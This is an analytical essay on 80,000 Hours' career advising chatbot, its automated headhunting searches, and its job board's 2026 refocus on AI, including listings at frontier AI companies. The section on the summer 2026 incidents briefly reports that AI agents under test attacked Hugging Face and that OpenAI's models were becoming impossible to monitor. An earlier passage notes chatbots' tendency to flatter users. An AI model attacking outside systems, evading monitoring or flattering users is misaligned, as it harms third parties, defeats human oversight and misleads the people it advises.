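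### Human advisers and an AI advisor

The advisers became more selective about applications in 2025, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%. They also began to contact talented people who could soon contribute to AI safety and offer them a call. Both changes suit an organisation that expects AI to advance quickly and has few advisers, though they leave less time for students who might need years of training. At the start of 2026, the four advisers aimed to hold roughly 300 calls in the first quarter, compared with an average of 329 a quarter in 2024.

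People who had calls in 2024 rated them 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. This rating is better evidence than the number of calls, but a useful call does not necessarily lead to a different job.

Readers who don't get a call with a human adviser can now talk to a chatbot. It began in late 2025 as "AdvisorBot", a test version that helped people prepare for those calls. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* told new users to start with the chatbot and apply to speak to a human adviser when they wanted more in-depth advice. The chatbot requires no application. It can search the job board, remember what a user has told it and send emails without being asked.

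JP Addison, one of the chatbot's developers, describes how it works in *AI Uplift for Careers* (2026). It runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable. The developers have not retrained the model, whose original training already covered much of 80,000 Hours' material, but they instruct it to search for details and recent information. Because chatbots tend to encourage everyone, they also test whether it will agree with users who correctly suspect that a job is beyond them. Addison has still seen it give poorly calibrated answers and advises users to discuss its conclusions with a friend or mentor. Users may also ask about jobs at Anthropic, so the chatbot's advice on those is another obvious thing to test.

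Addison says the chatbot will help a user who wants to find a job in animal welfare. If the user asks which cause to work on, it will bring up AI safety. A human adviser at 80,000 Hours might do much the same, but far more people can use the chatbot.

Addison points out that users can also choose to let it add what they say about themselves to the headhunting database. This could lead to a job they would never have seen advertised. The same conversation can therefore serve as career advice for the user and recruitment for an employer.

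### How a headhunting search works

Headhunting is the programme whose purpose is closest to changing careers, and 80,000 Hours has published more about its results than about those of the films or podcast. It mainly serves organisations that work on AI safety and governance. Until 2025 a search took a member of staff two to five hours. In late April that year the team launched an automated version:

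1. The hiring manager fills in a form about the kind of person they want.
2. A system built on a large language model searches 80,000 Hours' database and drafts a list of candidates.
3. A member of staff checks the list and sends it to the hiring manager, normally within two working days.

The human part of a search took as little as five minutes. At that speed, 100 searches would take about eight hours of staff time, compared with 350 hours at three and a half hours each. The team ran 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025, more than twice its previous quarterly record of 47. It could have run more, but there were too few suitable vacancies.

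The staff did not know how good the automated lists were. From 2023 until the 2025 review they had run 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. The true rate is probably higher, because about 264 of the searches were run in 2025 (the total minus those from earlier years) and many of the employers may not have hired anyone yet.

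Fifteen of the placements became known in 2025. 80,000 Hours thought the employers would probably have left these posts empty without its help, because they had not been considering the people they hired and those people had not applied by another route. This shows that the searches found new candidates, but without them the employers might still have hired the next best candidate.

In late 2025 the team shifted back towards searches in which a person does more of the work, with help from AI. 80,000 Hours thought that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones, and that the headhunters could use what they learned to improve the automated version.

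The reasoning is sound if posts differ enough in importance. Suppose a headhunter has time for either 100 quick searches, each with a 3% chance of leading to a hire, or 20 careful ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, the quick searches produce three hires and the careful ones two. But if the careful searches are for posts that matter five times as much, they do more than three times as much good.

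The team ran fewer searches in the last quarter of 2025 while it hired a specialist. It still reported 647 "strong new leads", meaning people a hiring manager contacted and had not known about before.

By mid-2026 a search usually involved a 15 to 30 minute call with the hiring manager, or at least a close reading of their comments on a first list. According to 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, the headhunter then uses Claude to write criteria for scoring the candidates, looks through the top 100 to 300 and picks out the ones worth sending. Lucia De Santis, who coordinated the hiring round that August, wrote that a headhunter typically works on at least five searches a week.

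Even so, the number of searches rose again. The team hired more headhunters and ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in the second quarter of 2026, 51% more than in the first. It was receiving more requests than it could handle, whereas a year earlier it had been short of vacancies.

### The people the searches missed

A hiring manager who asks 80,000 Hours for help has about a one in six chance of receiving a list that includes the person they eventually hire. This estimate comes from *Talent Database Lead*, 80,000 Hours' advertisement for someone to improve its database of more than 16,000 people. About half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in the database. For the searches 80,000 Hours considered most important, the share was closer to two thirds.

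A search could miss the person who was eventually hired either because they weren't in the database or because the search overlooked them. Of every 100 people hired, about 50 were in the database and 17 were on the list the employer received, so the searches found about a third of the hires who were in the database (ignoring anyone the headhunters added from elsewhere). If the database included everyone but the searches were no better at picking people out, the chance that the list included the person hired would rise from one in six to one in three. If the database stayed the same size but the searches never overlooked the right person, the chance would rise to one in two.

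No search will be that good, but the comparison suggests that knowing more about people may be as useful as adding more names. 80,000 Hours wants to do both. It says it can miss a suitable person because it knows too little about their experience, strengths or interests, much of which is hard to see in a CV. Collecting this information raises questions of consent, and the new recruit will have to find out what permission 80,000 Hours has to use each source.

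Even when an employer hires someone on the list, the search may not have made the difference, because that person might have applied anyway. If every employer filled the post and one in six hired someone on the list, the roughly 311 searches in the first half of 2026 would produce about 52 such hires. 80,000 Hours says it has helped to place more than 40 people since the start of 2025, a period that includes several hundred earlier searches. Slow hiring and missing reports could explain much of the gap, and so could hires in which the list played no part.

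Hiring managers contacted the candidates on these lists more than 2,000 times in the second quarter of 2026, 2.7 times as often as in the first. These contacts are a better sign than film views, because an employer has looked at a particular person and decided to get in touch. The number of placements matters more, but it is much smaller.

### The 2026 book and a larger staff

Penguin Random House published the new edition of the career guide in late May 2026 as *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. It has two new chapters on AI, one about AI's effects on the job market and one arguing that AI is the most pressing issue facing society. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, Todd also discussed on the podcast whether AI would take the jobs he recommends and which skills are still worth building.

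80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, part of the guide, estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. In 2022, Hilton estimated that 300 people were working directly on existential risk from AI. The two definitions differ, but if the field has grown that much, AI would score about one point lower for neglectedness under 80,000 Hours' old rules. The guide adds that many of the other risks from AI each have only tens of people working on them, which helps explain why the staff have been writing about more of them.

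80,000 Hours reached 50 staff in early 2026. Fifteen worked in operations, partly because the organisation had to take over finance and personnel work from Effective Ventures. Twelve worked on advising, headhunting and the job board, seven on the podcast, six on the website and four on video. Marketing and the chief executive's office had three each.

80,000 Hours plans to grow faster. In May it advertised eight positions with salaries from $90,000 to $253,000, and in August up to seven more in headhunting and the podcast. When a reader asked why an organisation founded 15 years earlier was still so small, Koehler answered that it had taken "hire slowly, have a high bar" somewhat too far. She thought not growing sooner was probably a mistake, though several changes of chief executive had also made hiring difficult. Its undated advertisement *Head of Recruiting* gives a target of 15 to 25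 hires a year, up from about ten.

### The strategy of May 2026

80,000 Hours (2026) now describes its focus as "existential-scale issues" that arise from advanced AI. Its examples are AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It still calls itself "cause-neutral", and says its activities would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem.

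In the strategy, 80,000 Hours assumes that AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040 and may come much sooner. The 2025 announcement gave earlier dates, but 80,000 Hours says it chose a cautious figure so that the strategy would not go out of date, and warns readers not to treat 2040 as its current forecast.

80,000 Hours' intended audience also includes the language models that its readers use. A student might ask a chatbot about careers, get an answer that draws on 80,000 Hours' articles and apply for a job in AI safety without ever visiting the site. 80,000 Hours would have changed her career, but its visit counts and engagement hours would not include her.

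## The job board since 2025

When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI in March 2025, its job board changed less than most of its programmes. Barnes, who runs the board, set a higher bar for jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change but kept listing them. In July 2026 he stopped listing those for experienced people.

### Highlighted jobs and a new list of employers

Barnes thought that a few of the jobs on the board could do far more good than the rest. In 2025 he asked experts to identify them, began to tag some jobs as highlighted, and tested ways of sorting vacancies by relevance as well as by date. At the end of the year 80,000 Hours reported that the existing order had performed best. It did not say how it measured performance, which matters because the order that gets the most clicks may not be the one that leads people to the most useful jobs.

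The board also has a page that lists selected employers. It used to show the top organisations in each problem area, but in 2025 the staff rebuilt it around organisations with promising jobs for helping AGI go well. The page had 54 entries on 11 November 2026, with tags such as AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear security and building effective altruism. None had a tag for global health, animal welfare or climate change. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours, was on the list.

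The staff spent less time looking for jobs in those three fields and relied more on outside evaluators. 80,000 Hours warned that it might therefore miss less established employers. For example, a good new malaria charity would be less likely to appear on the board if GiveWell had not yet examined it.

### The July 2026 decision

Barnes announced the larger change in 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*. The board would no longer list mid-career jobs (five to nine years of experience) or senior jobs (ten or more) in global health, animal welfare or climate change.

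Recent AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought it quite plausible that transformative AI would arrive within five years and quite likely that it would arrive by 2040. He doubted that things would go well by default, because so little time was left and so few people were working on the risks. Jobs in other fields would become relatively more important if AI progress stalled, but he considered a stall very unlikely. He concluded that experienced people would on average do significantly more good in jobs connected with transformative AI. He thought that making the arrival of such AI go well was the most important thing even for human health and animal welfare.

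This omits a middle case. If transformative AI arrived in 2038, a malaria programme that hired a good director in 2026 could save lives for 12 years before then. Whether she should have moved to AI depends on how those lives compare with what she would have added to AI safety, and Barnes estimated neither.

The board kept listing jobs at every level in biosecurity, nuclear security, building effective altruism and macrostrategy (research on the largest questions about humanity's future). Barnes thought powerful AI made all of these areas more important. He also thought biosecurity seemed good even apart from AI, though supporters of malaria work could say the same about their cause. He wanted people to keep asking where they could do the most good, even though 80,000 Hours was committed to its current answer.

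### Why junior jobs stayed

Barnes kept entry-level and junior jobs in the three fields because of the career capital they offer. Many global health and animal charities in the effective altruism movement value calibration (being as confident as the evidence justifies) and thinking in terms of expected value. He thought both skills were very useful in AI work and hard to learn elsewhere. He also planned to widen the criteria for early-career jobs slightly, which would partly make up for the senior jobs he had removed.

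Barnes acknowledged that he and the employers valued these jobs for different reasons. A charity that advertises for a junior researcher wants help with its own work, while Barnes hopes the researcher will later take her skills into AI. He thought this was still better for the charities than not listing their jobs.

Short timelines weaken this reasoning. Suppose a graduate starts a two-year job at an animal charity in January 2027. If transformative AI arrives five years after Barnes's post, she will have about two and a half years to use her new skills after the job ends. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) told podcast listeners on 30 November 2026 that AI could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though she stressed that there might be more time. If it did happen within 18 months, the graduate would still be working at the charity.

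### Objections to the change

Barnes answered several objections in his post. He accepted that progress is much easier in other fields, but thought AI's urgency and importance outweighed this. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much easier work in those fields would have to be to change his mind.

Another objection was that some people are better suited to other fields. Barnes replied that fit usually depends on the type of work, since every field needs operations, strategy and communications. That is a good answer for an accountant but a poor one for an epidemiologist who has spent ten years on malaria. The jobs he removed are the ones most likely to need such specialized knowledge.

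He also considered whether the board would lose users. Since the 2025 change of strategy, about 88% of them had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 8% only or mostly on other jobs, and 4% on a balance of the two. This suggests that most users would notice little difference, though the clicks may partly reflect which jobs the board showed, because the staff had already spent a year giving AI jobs more prominence and looking less hard for others.

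Employers may have lost less than it seems. In an earlier comment, Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires in the effective altruism movement happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. If that also holds for global health charities, they rarely relied on a job board to find a director. Hiring senior staff without public advertisements would also limit how much the board can do to move experienced people into AI.

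Some job seekers also complained that the movement urges people to work on AI when there are too few jobs for them. Barnes replied that applicants often have great credentials but lack the particular skills and background a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. One commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The July decision and Rodriguez's appeal could both make the shortage of jobs worse by pointing more experienced people towards the same vacancies.

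Barnes acknowledged that he could be wrong about prioritising AI. He made links to three other job boards, run by Probably Good, Animal Advocacy Careers and the Centre for Effective Altruism, more prominent and worked with them so that employers he had dropped could still advertise somewhere. Someone who advises students in Cambridge found it awkward to recommend several boards in one meeting. Barnes replied under *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026), suggesting his own board for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years and the others for people who are unsure.

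### The charge that the board is misleading

On 20 August 2026, the critic of the career-capital listings again called the job board misleading, in a one-sentence note without examples. Barnes thinks the board's tags and FAQ leave little risk of misunderstanding.

Whatever prompted it, the July decision strengthens the complaint. Someone who wants to fight malaria and finds a junior job at a malaria charity on the board will probably assume that 80,000 Hours recommends the job for that purpose. Barnes now lists such jobs mainly because the people who take them might later work on AI. He promised in July to make this reason clearer on the board. A short survey would show whether users understand it.

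### Clicks and placements

Users clicked through to vacancies 961,519 times in 2024, more than twice as often as in 2022. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a position through the board that year. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, because it can take a long time to hear of a placement and many people never report one.

| 2024 | Known placements only | If the true number is three times as high |
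|---|---|---|
| Placements | 142 | 426 |
| Clicks per placement | About 6,800 | About 2,300 |
| Vacancies published per placement | 39 | 13 |

Neither click count gives an applicant's chance of success, since one person may click on dozens of vacancies and apply for two. The placements also include some volunteer projects and grants. Even on the higher estimate, most vacancies on the board did not lead to a placement through it.

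80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 organisations that hire through the board and learned of around 181 more placements. It did not say when these people were hired, so comparing this figure with the 142 for 2024 does not show whether placements grew. The survey supports the view that the earlier count was too low, since asking employers revealed so many more placements.

Only 45 of the organisations gave usable answers about the quality of applicants. At those organisations, about 20.8% of top candidates came from the board, a large share for one source, though employers who had hired well through the board may have been more willing or able to answer. Employers also received more weak applications from the board than in 2024. Their median satisfaction was still 8 out of 10, perhaps because one excellent candidate makes up for having to reject many poor ones, or because the board is free for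 employers.

The survey did not establish how many of the hires would have happened anyway. An applicant might have seen the same vacancy in a newsletter, and the employer might have had a good second choice. If there were 426 placements in 2024, two thirds of the people would have found the job elsewhere, and the runner-up would have been just as good in half of the remaining cases, then the board changed the outcome of 71 hires. These shares are invented, but 80,000 Hours has not published data that could replace them. For headhunting, it counts only placements in which a search made some difference, so totals for the two services are not comparable.

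It is even harder to tell whether the jobs did any good. Someone who joins OpenAI's safety team counts as one placement, as does someone who joins a government office or a malaria charity. If critics are right that some jobs at AI companies do harm, those jobs also add to the total.

### Jobs at AI companies in late 2026

On 11 November 2026 the page of selected employers listed 39 open jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. FAR AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, had 17. Meta and xAI were not on the page, though the board may have listed individual jobs at either company elsewhere.

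For all three companies, the board lists only jobs in AI safety, policy and security. Barnes has said he does not post capabilities roles, meaning jobs that make the models more powerful, at any frontier company. The board has become stricter since early 2024, when it listed a product manager job at Anthropic.

It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours recommends policy jobs at AI companies. On the company pages, it says it is confident in recommending only "roles working on safety and security issues", but the heading above the vacancies includes policy. A policy employee might help to design good regulation or lobby against it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), its employee Rob Wiblin wrote on 3 November that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had just produced a "counterproductive AI bill". The 80,000 Hours job board was advertising policy jobs at all three companies at the time.

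The warnings have varied by company and date. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Google DeepMind* page linked to the organisation's article about working at a leading AI company but had no warning of its own. In March, 80,000 Hours expressed concern on its *OpenAI* page about the company's safety record and advised against almost all jobs there. It added that OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work inside the company could be extremely important.

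On 24 November, 80,000 Hours took a much sterner line in *Anthropic*. It accused the frontier companies in general of "gambling with our future" by racing towards AI that improves itself. It told readers to take a safety job at one only if they were confident that it would improve safety more than their other options, and had tested their reasoning on other people, such as 80,000 Hours' advisers.

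This warning is far better than the mild one that critics attacked in 2024, because it tells applicants what they need to find out before accepting a job. But applicants see it only if they open the company's page. The page of selected employers had the same neutral description for all three companies, calling each a "frontier AI research and product company" with teams working on alignment, policy and security.

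### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave its account in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). 80,000 Hours criticised the companies openly that autumn. In October Wiblin wrote that OpenAI's models were becoming impossible to monitor and that the company had just fired three people working on the problem.

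The incidents do not seem to have changed which jobs the board accepts. It listed 30 jobs at OpenAI in March and 28 in November, under the same rule. 80,000 Hours has not publicly linked the incidents to its listings, and none of its newsletter posts from late September to the end of November had a title about the job board. The tougher warning may be partly a response to the events of the summer, but the page gives no date or reason for it. The danger it describes is AI that improves itself.

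Some of what 80,000 Hours reported that autumn weakens its case for listing these jobs. Wiblin also accused the companies of "dubious firings" and of adding clauses that gag their staff. Such clauses raise the same problem as OpenAI's old exit agreements, and researchers are less useful if the company can dismiss them for what they find.

### Whether anyone should work there

Geoffrey Miller, who had wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign against AGI, complained in 2025 that the board still advertised jobs at companies that put humanity at risk. Barnes asked which of the jobs he considered capabilities work. Miller replied that Barnes was assuming people can, at least in principle, control AI far more capable than themselves. If they can't, he argued, safety research at these companies only creates a false sense of security, and effective altruists should denounce the industry and tell talented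 young people to stay out of it.

Miller's conclusion depends on an unproven claim, and his argument about safety research does little to weaken the separate case for security jobs. Another commenter thought people could do a tremendous amount of good or harm at OpenAI, and wanted the board to list jobs there to make the good more likely.

Another critic on the EA Forum gave the same advice as Miller without relying on his claim. He argued that companies press staff so hard to produce better models that safety work ends up helping with the next release. He added that potential whistleblowers need seniority to learn anything important, and probably get only one chance to use what they learn. He also doubted the career-capital argument, because anyone a frontier company would hire as a researcher can already do good research elsewhere. He recommended groups such as METR, Apollo Research and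 Redwood Research, all of which are on the board's page of selected employers.

80,000 Hours agrees with part of this. Its article about working at frontier companies again rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harmful work anyway, this time because the person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher is more valuable, provided the research reduces the risk. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which helped developers control their models but also arguably sped up the whole field.

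In March 2026 the article's overall verdict was "it's complicated", and it described frontier companies as an important option to consider. The November warning sets a higher standard for applicants, because someone who finds the question complicated does not have a confident case.

80,000 Hours also tries to influence people who already work in the AI industry. Its *What should you do next?* (2026) tells them that they have rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. Its examples come from OpenAI, where some current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung left to join what is now the British government's AI Security Institute, where she is chief technology officer, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded the AI Futures Project. Leung's and Kokotajlo's careers are better evidence for the value of experience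 at OpenAI than for staying there to change the company.

### How another board lists the same jobs

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a smaller board, which had about 7,900 visitors a month in mid-2026. It began listing full-time jobs in April 2026, with help from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. Unlike the 80,000 Hours board, it tags each job with its "routes to impact", which separate direct impact from career capital.

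In June 2026 *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a job in alignment research at OpenAI under both routes. An AI-written summary covered the duties, the salary of $250,000 to $445,000 and the ideal candidate. The listing included no warning about the company. In September the same board listed a security job at Anthropic for its "direct high impact" alone.

These labels answer the question that 80,000 Hours once said it could not feasibly answer for each job. They also give a more favourable impression of OpenAI than 80,000 Hours does. Because the two boards share listings, an applicant could see a job without 80,000 Hours' warning about the employer.
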